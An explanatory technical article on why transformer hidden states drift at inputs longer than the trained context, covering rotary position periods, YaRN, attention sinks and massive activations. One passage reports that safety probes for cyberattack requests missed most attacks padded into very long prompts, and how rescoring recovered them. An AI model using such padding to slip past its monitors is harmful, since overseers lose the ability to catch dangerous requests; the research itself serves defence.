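# How hidden states shift when transformers run beyond their trained context length

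## How transformers represent position, and what lies beyond the trained length

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. A model's *trained context length* is the length of the longest sequence it was trained on. Many uses require longer inputs, such as a whole codebase or the full log of a software agent's work. The model can still compute an answer for these inputs, but past some point the answers get worse, often abruptly.

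Much of the trouble appears in the hidden states, or activations, which are the vectors the network computes for each token on the way to its prediction. On long inputs, these vectors can drift away from those produced in training. The drift matters for output quality. It also matters to people who read the vectors directly, for instance to catch dangerous requests, because they usually build their tools on short texts.

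### One token through one layer

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token. That vector begins the token's *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the original vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. *Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,120 numbers per state, 48 layers and 40 attention heads per layer for Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025.

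Each layer does two things, attention and then a small feed-forward network (the MLP), with a normalisation step that rescales the vectors to keep their size under control. Attention moves information between tokens. Each head multiplies the state $h_i$ of token $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

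The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of channels in the head. The softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output $z_i$ is the weighted average of the values. The sums run only over $j \le i$ because a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, has a causal mask that limits each token to using itself and earlier tokens. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP then transforms each token's vector and adds its own result.

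The MLP, the normalisation and the additions all act on one token at a time. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a sequence of identical tokens. Without position encoding, every query matches every key equally well, so each attention weight for token $i$ equals $1/i$ and the model gives the same output at every position. Word order has to enter somewhere, and in most current models it enters through attention.

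### Rotary position encoding

Some earlier language models stored a learned vector for each position and added it to the token's vector. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares this scheme with its main successor in a one-layer model. The additive scheme differs by putting position into the hidden state itself, so queries and keys both carry it. A model of this type with a trained length of 4,096 has no trained vector for position 5,000.

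Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, leaves the state alone and rotates the queries and keys instead. It splits the $d_k$ channels of a head into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $m$ it turns pair $i$ by the angle $m\theta_i$, where

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d_k}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d_k}{2} - 1,$$

and the base $b$ is a constant, often 10,000 and in newer models up to 10 million. The pair with $i = 0$ turns by one radian per token. With a base of 10,000 the slowest pair turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, and it needs more than 50,000 tokens to come full circle. Write $R(m)$ for all these rotations together. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is then, apart from the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$,

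$$(R(m)\,q)^\top (R(n)\,k) = q^\top R(m)^\top R(n)\, k$$
$$= q^\top R(n-m)\, k .$$

The second line holds because $R(m)^\top$ turns each pair back by $m\theta_i$ and $R(n)$ turns it forward by $n\theta_i$, so the net turn is $(n-m)\theta_i$, which depends only on the offset between the two tokens. Tokens at positions 50 and 60 therefore get the same relative rotation as tokens at 100,050 and 100,060.

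### What a longer input changes

A large position index therefore does not by itself alter a hidden state. If every index in a text goes up by 2,000, every attention score stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from the scores.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, checked this on LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model. They shifted the position indices of 50 texts of 4,096 tokens by as much as 2,000 and measured how much the attention weights changed. The identity is mathematically exact, but with bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to train large models, the weights changed a little. The effect disappeared with 32-bit numbers. The first token in the sequence accounted for most of the change, and the error in its scores grew as the texts got longer, from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

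That leak may bear on a result from Huo and Li (2026). In *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, they trained a small model on 768-token sequences and ran it on about 16,000 tokens. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss, lower being better) reached 62.9. They attribute the failure to rotation angles that did not occur in training. But the layers that use RoPE in their model look back only 256 tokens, so every offset in the long run had already occurred in training, and in exact arithmetic the extra length introduced nothing new to those layers. Variants with the same architecture and data that reuse a short cycle of angles stayed at about 7 to 8, so something about the index did matter in practice. Rounding is a possible cause, though Huo and Li do not test it.

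Apart from rounding, a long input can change the hidden states in three ways. The most obvious is through longer offsets. A model trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens has never compared two tokens more than 32,767 positions apart, but in a text of 100,000 tokens the last token is 99,999 positions from the first. About a third of the last token's offsets are still familiar, because its nearest 32,768 tokens are at the same distances as in a short text. The attention scores at the other two thirds are untested, and how bad they are depends on how fast the rotary pair rotates.

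Then there are more tokens in the softmax. Suppose that one relevant token scores 5 and all the others score 0. Among 1,000 tokens the relevant one gets about 13% of the weight. Among 100,000 it gets about 0.15%, though its own score has not changed. Even with perfect relative scores, then, attention weights depend on how many tokens come before. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, make this precise. If the score is a function $f$ of the offset alone, the denominator of the softmax at position $i$ is

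$$Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)},$$

which grows with $i$. Whether the growth matters far into a text depends on the tail. If the sum converges, because far-away tokens get very low scores, $Z_i$ settles down and position stops mattering; if the sum keeps growing, so does the dilution.

Ruscio and colleagues measured this dependence in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. They calculated how much of the variation in a head's attention absolute position explains beyond what the offset explains. In the most affected head of each model, the share was 5%, 11% and 24%. When they removed the causal mask, so that every softmax ran over the same number of tokens, 9% to 35% of the original effect remained. They attributed the rest to position-dependent content in the residual stream. The effect was almost entirely confined to the first 25 tokens,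 which is consistent with a sum that settles quickly. But these models can handle far more than 256 tokens, and the measurement doesn't show how $Z_i$ behaves at 100,000.

The remaining route is through changes made by earlier layers. Each layer computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so a change in layer 3 affects the attention scores in every later layer. Huber and colleagues found that differences compound in this way in Llama 4 Scout. They repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times, filling 131,072 positions, and compared the state of the same token, near the end of the block, across the copies. The queries were identical before rotation but differed after it, and the states moved further apart from layer to layer. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the rotation, but rotation alone cannot be the cause, since the offsets inside each copy are the same. More likely,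 the later copies differ because attention can reach back into the earlier ones, or because of rounding. Whatever started the differences, the useful finding is that they grew with depth.

### Three cases

The phrase "running at long context" covers situations that have little in common, and evidence from one often does not apply to another.

*Direct extrapolation* means running the unmodified model on inputs longer than its trained context length. Llama 4 Scout is the best-known commercial example, though not a pure one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertises a context window of 10 million tokens, about 39 times the 256K used in both pre-training and post-training. Meta's evidence is a set of tests that retrieve a planted fact from a long text, along with the prediction loss over 10 million tokens of code. But some of Scout's layers have no position encoding, Meta rescales the attention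 scores at inference, and a stage it calls "mid-training" included specialised long-context data whose length the announcement does not give. Few people could try the full window at launch, because outside providers limited Scout to 128,000 or 328,000 tokens, according to Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

*Jet-Long* (2026) reports the perplexity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on long books at seven lengths. The unmodified model's perplexity stayed between 8.6 and 9.3 at the five shortest lengths, then rose to 19.2 at the sixth and 79.4 at the longest.

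*Context extension without training* changes the position encoding or the scaling of attention when the model runs, and leaves the weights alone. Qwen3-8B is an example of this too. Qwen gives its context length as 32,768 tokens natively and 131,072 with YaRN, a method that slows some of the rotations so that long offsets produce angles from the trained range. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this fourfold extension as applied at inference. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) confirms that Qwen3 has no built-in YaRN, and contrasts it with Olmo 3, whose developers pre-trained it with YaRN. The two cases are easy to confuse because both models end up with "YaRN" in their configuration, but only Olmo 3's weights adapted to it.

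In the *Jet-Long* measurements, YaRN lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-8B-Base at the longest length from 79.4 to 10.2. It raised perplexity slightly at the shorter lengths, for example from 9.3 to 11.5 at the fourth length. But perplexity overstates how well YaRN works. Gelberg and colleagues ran a model with YaRN at up to twice its trained length and found that it behaved much like a model whose input they had cut to the trained length. Both kept their perplexity steady but failed to retrieve facts placed far back. Predicting the next word of a book mostly takes recent text, so a model can score well while using almost none of the rest.

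*Long positions inside a fine-tuned window* are late in absolute terms but covered by further training. For example, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training Qwen2.5-Turbo first at 4,096 tokens and then in stages at 32,768, 65,536, 131,072 and finally 262,144, with 40% of the sequences at each stage at the current maximum length. Position 200,000 is therefore within the trained range, but position 800,000 is not, even though the model accepts up to a million tokens, because the last fourfold extension again relies on YaRN and a companion method at inference. The same model can thus fall under two of the headings, depending on the position.

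A training window can be much longer than the offsets a model is trained on. Huber and colleagues trained a small model on a window of 128,000 tokens, but they filled it with short documents (half had fewer than about 470 words) and masked them from one another. The position indices went up to 128,000, but the offsets never exceeded the length of a single document. Attention scores depend on the offsets, so by that measure the model has a short trained context length. Long offsets may also make up only a small part of training. All Qwen3 models were trained on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 and then "hundreds of billions" in sequences of 32,768, so only something like one per cent of the data included the longer offsets.

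### Reading activations on short and long inputs

The hidden states that a model produces at one layer while processing a body of text form a cloud of points with a centre, a spread and a shape. *Distribution shift* means that new inputs produce a cloud that differs from a reference cloud in any of these. For the model's own later layers, the relevant reference is the set of states that occurred in training. For a tool built on the model, it is the set of states used to fit the tool. An activation at position 200,000 of Qwen2.5-Turbo may therefore be ordinary compared with the training states but far from those used to fit a tool, if the tool's builder used prompts of 200 tokens.

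Probes and steering vectors both rely on the observation that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. For example, subtracting the average layer-15 hidden state of a thousand English sentences from that of a thousand French ones gives a vector $w$, called a *concept direction*. The projection $w^\top x$ of a new state $x$ will tend to be high for French text and low for English. A *probe* is a small classifier that computes $w^\top x + b$ and labels the text French when the result is above zero, with $w$ and $b$ usually fitted to labelled examples. A *steering vector* is a direction added to the state while the model runs. Adding a multiple of $w$ may push the model to continue in French.

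*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) showed that linear classifiers can identify where in a prompt the relevant document sits from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. It used 110,000 prompts and a separate classifier for each layer. A probe for another concept has to work with hidden states that also contain this positional information.

The simplest way for length to break a probe is to add the same vector $c$ to every state. The probe then computes $w^\top x + w^\top c + b$. The direction $w$ still separates French from English as well as before, but every score shifts by $w^\top c$. If that shift is large, the probe classifies either every input or no input as French. Adjusting the threshold would fix this, but no threshold will help if the concept has rotated to another direction.

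Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The simplest probe, which averages $w^\top x$ over all tokens in the prompt, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts. They made the long prompts by padding a harmful request with code.

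Comparisons by Kramár and colleagues show that shifted activations need not be the main reason a probe misses attacks in long prompts. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens will hide a short harmful passage even if every activation is the same as it would be in a short prompt. When they trained the probe with averaging but scored prompts by the highest value of a moving average, it missed only 1.73% of long attacks, so the probe's direction evidently kept much of its signal. The same probe also raised false alarms on 13.55% of harmless long prompts, against 1.01% of harmless short ones. This increase could also occur without shifted activations, because a maximum over more tokens has more chances to produce a false alarm. Separating these effects of scoring more tokens from real changes in the hidden states requires examining the states directly.

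## Rotary angles at positions beyond the trained length

The rotary angles are the easiest part of the shift to examine, because they depend only on a model's configuration and not on the text. For one query and one key at offset $d$, rotary pair $i$ adds

$$a_i\cos(d\,\theta_i) + b_i\sin(d\,\theta_i)$$

to the attention score. The contents of the two tokens set $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the offset enters only through the angle $d\theta_i$. The pair comes full circle after $T_i = 2\pi/\theta_i$ tokens, its *period*. If the period is shorter than the trained context length, training covered the whole circle. If it is longer, training covered only an arc that starts at zero, and the weights never had to produce sensible scores for the rest.

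### The periods of Llama 3

Llama 3 8B has 64 pairs per head, a base of 500,000 and a trained context length of 8,192. The period of pair $i$ is therefore

$$T_i = 2\pi \times 500{,}000^{\,i/64},$$

and each pair takes about 23% longer to come round than the one before it. Pair 34 needs about 6,700 tokens. Pair 35 needs 8,219, just more than the trained length, so pairs 35 to 63 never complete a turn in training. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, arrive at the same count, 29 of the 64 pairs. On an input of 32,768 tokens, pairs 35 to 41 complete at least one turn, and the other 22 reach four times their largest trained angle.

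| Pair | Period (tokens) | Turns at offset 8,191 | Turns at offset 32,767 | Part of the circle reached for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.28 | 1,304 | 5,215 | none |
| 34 | 6,700 | 1.22 | 4.89 | none |
| 35 | 8,219 | 0.997 | 3.99 | 0.3% |
| 38 | 15,200 | 0.54 | 2.16 | 46% |
| 41 | 28,100 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 71% |
| 42 | 34,500 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 71% |
| 50 | 178,000 | 0.046 | 0.18 | 14% |
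| 63 | 2,560,000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 1% |

The last column shows that the count of 29 overstates the problem at both ends of the range. Pair 35 already covers almost every angle in training. Pair 63 does leave its trained range, but it turns only 4.6 degrees instead of 1.2, which changes its contribution to the score by at most 6% of the pair's amplitude. The pairs in between reach many new angles, and the pair whose period roughly equals the input length always reaches the most. In pair 42, the rotation spreads queries and keys over 85 degrees in training and 342 degrees at 32,768 tokens, so any tight clusters they form disperse.

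The boundary at one full turn is also gradual, because long offsets are rare in training. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, an offset of 1 occurs 8,191 times and an offset of 8,191 occurs once. Offsets longer than three quarters of the sequence make up about a sixteenth of all query-key combinations. Pair 34 therefore completed its circle in training, but with few examples of the last part.

The idea of such a boundary goes back to Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*. They studied Llama 2, which has a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 4,096, so the last 36 of its 128 channels (18 pairs) don't complete a full turn within the trained length. When they ran fine-tuned versions of the 7B model on long inputs, the average score from the first 92 channels stayed fairly stable while the score from the last 36 swung widely, and perplexity rose sharply at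 the same lengths. Two interventions suggest that the link is causal. Capping the position index at 4,096 for only those 36 channels made the scores much steadier and improved extrapolation. Deleting the 36 channels and then fine-tuning gave a model that ran past 20,000 tokens and did much better than one fine-tuned with all its channels.

Liu and colleagues also changed the base, then fine-tuned at the original length of 4,096 tokens. Both larger and smaller bases extrapolated better than 10,000. A smaller base makes every pair rotate faster. Gains accelerated as the base fell past about 2,608, 1,304 and 652, the values at which the slowest pair completes a quarter, a half and a full turn within 4,096 tokens. A larger base lengthens the periods of the pairs that had already completed a turn, and it works up to a clear limit. Their formula puts this limit at the new period of the first pair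 that had not completed a turn under the original base, or about 129,000 tokens for a base of 1,000,000.

The two bases give very different results past that point. After fine-tuning on 16,000 tokens, the model with base 1,000,000 had a perplexity of 7.07 at 128K tokens, 76.8 at 256K and 4,915 at a million. With base 500, perplexity was 9.49, 12.4 and 51.3 at the same lengths. The small base therefore avoids the sharp rise in perplexity, but performs somewhat worse at lengths the large base can handle. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) rightly cautions against reading the formula as a hard limit for every model.

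### Angles between the trained ones

Pairs that turn many times in training look much safer, since a new offset only brings them back to a part of the circle they have already visited, though not necessarily to exactly the same angles. Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Resonance RoPE* that the usual periods are not whole numbers of tokens, so each turn starts at a slightly different point from the last.

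In a model trained on 64 tokens, a pair of dimensions with a period of 35.33 tokens turns by 10.19 degrees per token. Offset 0 gives an angle of 0 degrees and offset 36 gives 6.8 degrees, and no trained offset gives an angle between these two. Offset 71 gives 3.4 degrees, halfway between them. To avoid such new angles, Resonance RoPE rounds every period to the nearest whole number. With a period of 35, offset 71 gives the same angle as offset 1, and no offset gives an angle that was absent from training.

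The experiments used small two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 64 tokens and run on 256. In the tasks, each token is a sum, modulo 17, of four earlier tokens, so later tokens are no harder to predict than early ones and any failure must come from position. Rounding raised accuracy on the new positions from 69.6% to 75.3% in one task and from 18.0% to 29.8% in another. In a third it lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.6%, probably because the slow pairs, which rounding does not help, caused most of the errors. Adding YaRN, which slows those pairs, raised accuracy in the third task to 95.9%, and adding rounding as well raised it to 98.3%.

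The effect should be smaller for a large model, because 8,192 offsets leave an average of 0.04 degrees between neighbouring trained angles, whereas 64 offsets leave 5.6 degrees. Consistent with this, after the same researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models with YaRN, rounding raised average scores on a set of long-document tasks by 0.2 to 1 point. The argument is sound, but gaps between trained angles are a minor problem compared with the arcs that the slow pairs never reach in training.

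Rounding also doesn't prevent new combinations of angles beyond the trained length. Each fast pair repeats, but all of them together repeat only after the least common multiple of their periods, which for Llama 2 exceeds $7\times10^{51}$ tokens. Huo and Li avoid new combinations in their small models with a harmonic variant, in which every pair makes a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, so the full set of rotations repeats every 256 tokens. In a test at about 16,000 tokens, where the model had to pick a five-digit key from eight candidates, this variant scored 100% in English, while standard RoPE scored 13%, close to the chance level of 12.5%. But the rotary layers of both versions look back only 256 tokens, so retrieval over longer distances depends on other layers, which have no position encoding. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of unseen angles.

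Fast pairs also in effect add noise that depends on distance, a problem unrelated to new angles. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) treats the combined contribution of these pairs as a function of offset and proves that, over a long enough window, its average is close to zero and its variance is close to half the sum of the squared amplitudes. For a query about a country, the key for "France" may score higher than the key for "chair" at one distance and lower at another, though neither token has changed. The noise grows with the window because more pairs turn often enough to count as fast.

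Rescaling the fast pairs in two models, without further training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the largest gains among many tasks, but they show that a pair can reduce accuracy at long range even if it covered its whole circle in training.

### Comparing the distributions of angles

Counting periods sorts the pairs into two groups. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective*, put a number on the shift in each pair instead. They divide the circle into 360 bins and compute the share $F_k(L)$ of positions from 0 to $L-1$ whose angle falls in bin $k$. The disturbance from extending length $L$ to $L'$ is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

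$$D = \sum_{k} F_k(L')\,\log\frac{F_k(L')+\epsilon}{F_k(L)+\epsilon}.$$

Because the constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, a bin that was empty in training but is now in use makes a large contribution, while a bin that falls out of use contributes almost nothing. This asymmetry is deliberate, since not revisiting an angle seen in training should not hurt the model's performance.

For each pair of dimensions, Wu, Gu and colleagues compared keeping the rotation speed unchanged with position interpolation, which divides the speed by the extension factor. For a pair that covers only a small arc in training, interpolation restores that arc almost exactly, while the unmodified rotation puts most of its angles into bins that were empty in training. For many other pairs, the unmodified rotation stays closer to the training angles, because slowing a pair that has already covered its circle can create angles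 that training lacked. They therefore chose the option with the lower disturbance for each pair, with a threshold for near ties.

On Llama 2, extending the context from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens gave an average disturbance of 0.0241 with interpolation of all pairs, 0.0256 with YaRN and 0.0067 with their mixture. At 16,384 tokens, the averages were 0.0337, 0.0354 and 0.0229. The methods ranked in the same order on performance, though by small margins. After fine-tuning, the 7B model extended to 16,384 tokens with the mixture scored 30.1 on the LongBench-E collection of long-document tasks, against 28.9 and 28.7 for the other methods and 26.6 for the original model. Deliberately raising the disturbance in the 13B model by interpolating fewer channels lowered its score from 31.2 to 30.7.

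These gains are modest, and fine-tuning for 500 to 1,000 steps probably made up for much of the disturbance. The measure also gives every pair the same weight, however much the model relies on it. It describes only the angles, and keeping every angle on the trained grid does not guarantee hidden states like those in training, as *Jet-Long* acknowledges of its own method.

### One pair that causes most of the failure

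Trained models do not use their rotary pairs evenly. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, measured how much each pair contributes to the scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random weights the contributions were nearly equal, but after training they concentrated in the slower pairs. If a model depends mostly on a few pairs, unseen angles in those pairs could cause most of the damage.

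In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) made the rotation speeds learnable, with one adjustable factor for each of 32 pairs of dimensions, and trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Training left the fast pairs near their usual speeds and almost stopped the slowest ones. One pair between these two groups came to carry most of the positional signal. In the largest model it was pair 17, with a period of 4,170 tokens. Removing it raised the loss by 0.76 nats, enough to double the perplexity, while removing any other pair raised the loss by at most 0.07 nats. The dominant pair's period was 2.0 to 2.3 times the trained length in models trained on web text at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and about 2.6 times in a model trained on code at 2,048 tokens.

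A rotary pair with a period of 4,170 tokens makes about half a turn over the trained window. Its average contribution to the attention score follows the negative half of a sine wave, so within the window it lowers the scores of earlier tokens or leaves them unchanged. The contribution crosses zero at an offset of about 2,085, just past the window, and becomes positive. It peaks at an offset of about 3,130, where it raises the scores of tokens farther back than any in training by as much as its largest penalty within the window.

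A theorem by Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie may explain why training leads to such a speed. They measure how well a pair separates offset $r$ from offset 0 by $1-\cos(\theta r)$, which grows until half a turn and then falls, so distant tokens begin to look near again. If the relevant information lies within $W$ tokens, the best speed that avoids this ambiguity is $\theta = \pi/W$, with a period of $2W$. When $W$ is the trained length, this is close to what the learnable models found. In their experiment on synthetic sequences with blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average speed in a small model followed $3.02/W$, close to the predicted $\pi/W$. They do not claim that one speed is best for natural text, which mixes many distances.

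Karypis and colleagues then ran their models unmodified on up to 4,096 tokens, twice the trained length. Loss rose more steeply in the models with learned speeds than in ordinary RoPE models. Interpolating only the dominant one of the 32 pairs stopped the loss from exploding, and the largest model then had a perplexity of 8.97 at positions 2,048 to 4,095. With the full YaRN recipe, which rescales the pairs and also sharpens attention, the same model reached 8.78 and an ordinary RoPE model of the same size reached 8.86. Within the trained window, the three perplexities were 10.11, 10.11 and 10.14. The paper shows the loss of the unmodified runs only as a curve, so it gives no average to compare with the 8.97.

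The failing run and the repaired one have the same weights and the same number of tokens in each softmax, and differ only in how fast one of the 32 rotary pairs turns. Most of the sudden failure at twice the trained length must therefore come from that pair's angles, not from the other pairs or from attention being diluted over more tokens. The other pairs and the missing sharpening probably account for some of the remaining gap between 8.97 and 8.78.

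It is less clear how far this applies to existing models. Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no dominant pair. Their positional signal was spread over several pairs that each contributed much less, which fits their gentler decline, so repairing just one pair would probably help less. The Llama 2 experiments also point to a group of pairs, since the last 18 together caused the problem.

The evidence for the rescue is also limited to perplexity at twice the trained length. Beyond that length, Karypis and colleagues tested retrieval only with the full YaRN method. Overall perplexity can improve while a model still fails at a task. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie ran Llama 2 7B with position interpolation on 16,000 tokens of short arithmetic problems. Interpolation could lower overall perplexity, but perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 from guessing uniformly among ten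 digits.

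## Attention sinks and massive activations as anchors, and their failure on long inputs

Unfamiliar angles change attention scores, but the effect on the hidden states depends on how each head distributes its attention. Many heads in a trained model put most of their weight on the first token of the text. The first token keeps that weight only while it outscores thousands of others, which is harder on long inputs.

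### A place for unused attention

Because softmax weights add up to 1, a head with a narrow function must put its weight somewhere even at the many tokens where it has nothing to retrieve. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token, a marker that opens every text. In the paper's example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends to the marker.

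A token that collects weight in this way is an *attention sink*. Sinks are common, especially in larger models. Barbero and colleagues ran 170 prompts through the Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

Researchers described the pattern as early as 2019, under names such as "null attention". The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues, who introduced StreamingLLM in 2023. They wanted to run a model on an endless stream of text while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. According to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of storage, and then perplexity jumped by orders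 of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens permanently brought perplexity back down.

Those four tokens carry almost no content, so the model most likely needed them as a place to put unused attention weight. If the stored window is shorter than the trained length, the model saw every offset in it during training. Losing the sink can therefore break a model even when none of its rotary angles are new.

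### From massive activation to sink

The process that makes the first token an attention sink starts in the hidden states. In the middle layers of most language models, a few channels of the first token's state hold *massive activations*, values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in Llama and Qwen models.

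The first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its state towards one particular direction $s$. In one or two early layers, the feed-forward network responds to that direction very strongly. For a few output channels $k$ it behaves approximately like

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2,$$

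where $\tilde h$ is the normalised state and $\lambda_k$ is very large. All these channels share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. In Llama 3 8B, channels 788, 1384 and 4062 out of 4,096 stand out. The identity of the token hardly matters. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, and the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere.

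Later layers add far smaller values to these channels, so the spike stays in the residual stream until one of the last layers adds a value of similar size and opposite sign. Suppose that, in a layer before then, two of a state's 4,096 channels hold 1,000 and the others are around 1. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the state by its Euclidean norm and multiplies it by $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the two large values become about 45 and the others about 0.045. This nearly erases the differences between opening words, and because the spikes keep the same proportions, the normalised vector is almost the same for every text. The first token's key is a linear function of this vector, so it hardly varies either, and a head can learn to score it above the other keys by default.

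Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same sequence in Qwen3-4B, a model that has no special opening marker. The first token's state looked ordinary until layer 7, where it grew several hundredfold. From then on, its direction stayed almost the same across layers and inputs from different tasks. Strong sinks appeared in layer 8.

They then weakened the first token by setting its channels to zero before each later attention layer, starting with those that the normalisation weights amplify most. Zeroing 10% of the channels raised the average score on five short question-answering benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9. Zeroing every channel lowered it to 37.9. The gain is too small to mean much, but the drop agrees with the StreamingLLM result that a model trained with a sink needs to keep it.

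The same spikes make activations harder to study, because one token with a spike can dominate any average over a text's hidden states, including the average reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few learned features).

### Sinks without massive activations

Standard models build their sinks through this chain, but sinks can form in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation and measured the *sink ratio*, the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The standard model had a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. Adding a second normalisation after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, at 44.7%. Replacing the normalisation with a bounded function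 applied to each channel separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%.

The order in which the attention sink and the massive activation appear can also vary between prompts in the same model. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, ran 50 prompts through Qwen3. The sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40, but the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. It therefore came too late to explain the sink in the first group.

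Rizwan and colleagues added gates to a small softmax model. A gate is a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output, so the head can contribute nothing without needing an attention sink. The largest activation roughly halved, from 74.9 to 36.2, but the average attention weight on the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%.

Their models have about a million parameters, were trained on sequences of 96 tokens, and were tested on at most 768 tokens, far short of the million in the title. Across three training runs, the ungated model put 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5% of its attention on the first token, so the small drop with gating could easily be chance. The gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69.

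Gating does remove sinks in a large model. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Qiu and colleagues on a 15B model, whose gates averaged 0.12. Attention weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activations fell from about 1,053 to 94. A version in which all heads shared one gate value also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of the weight on the first token, which is better evidence than the small models provide that sinks and massive activations can occur separately.

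Massive activations still matter in models that have them. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that replace most softmax layers with recurrent layers that need less compute. The massive activations rise just before each remaining softmax layer. Deleting only the four largest values at the input of each of these softmax layers lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64%, depending on the model. Large values in the residual stream thus appear where softmax attention can use them, as one would expect from Sun and colleagues' account.

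### Why training produces sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from *over-mixing*, in which many attention layers average values over many tokens until the tokens' states become too similar to distinguish. A head that attends to the sink mixes in almost nothing, so the states stay distinct.

They support the argument with a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

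$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, and each path is a sequence of tokens that the change can travel through, one step per layer. The factor $\bar\alpha$ for a step is the attention weight summed over heads, plus a term for staying at the same token. A sink lowers the weights between ordinary tokens. If every head puts 80% of its weight on the sink, at most 20% is left for other tokens, and a change that has to pass between tokens twice shrinks to at most 4% of what it would be with no sink and the same pattern of attention. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, but in a real model the change would alter them too.

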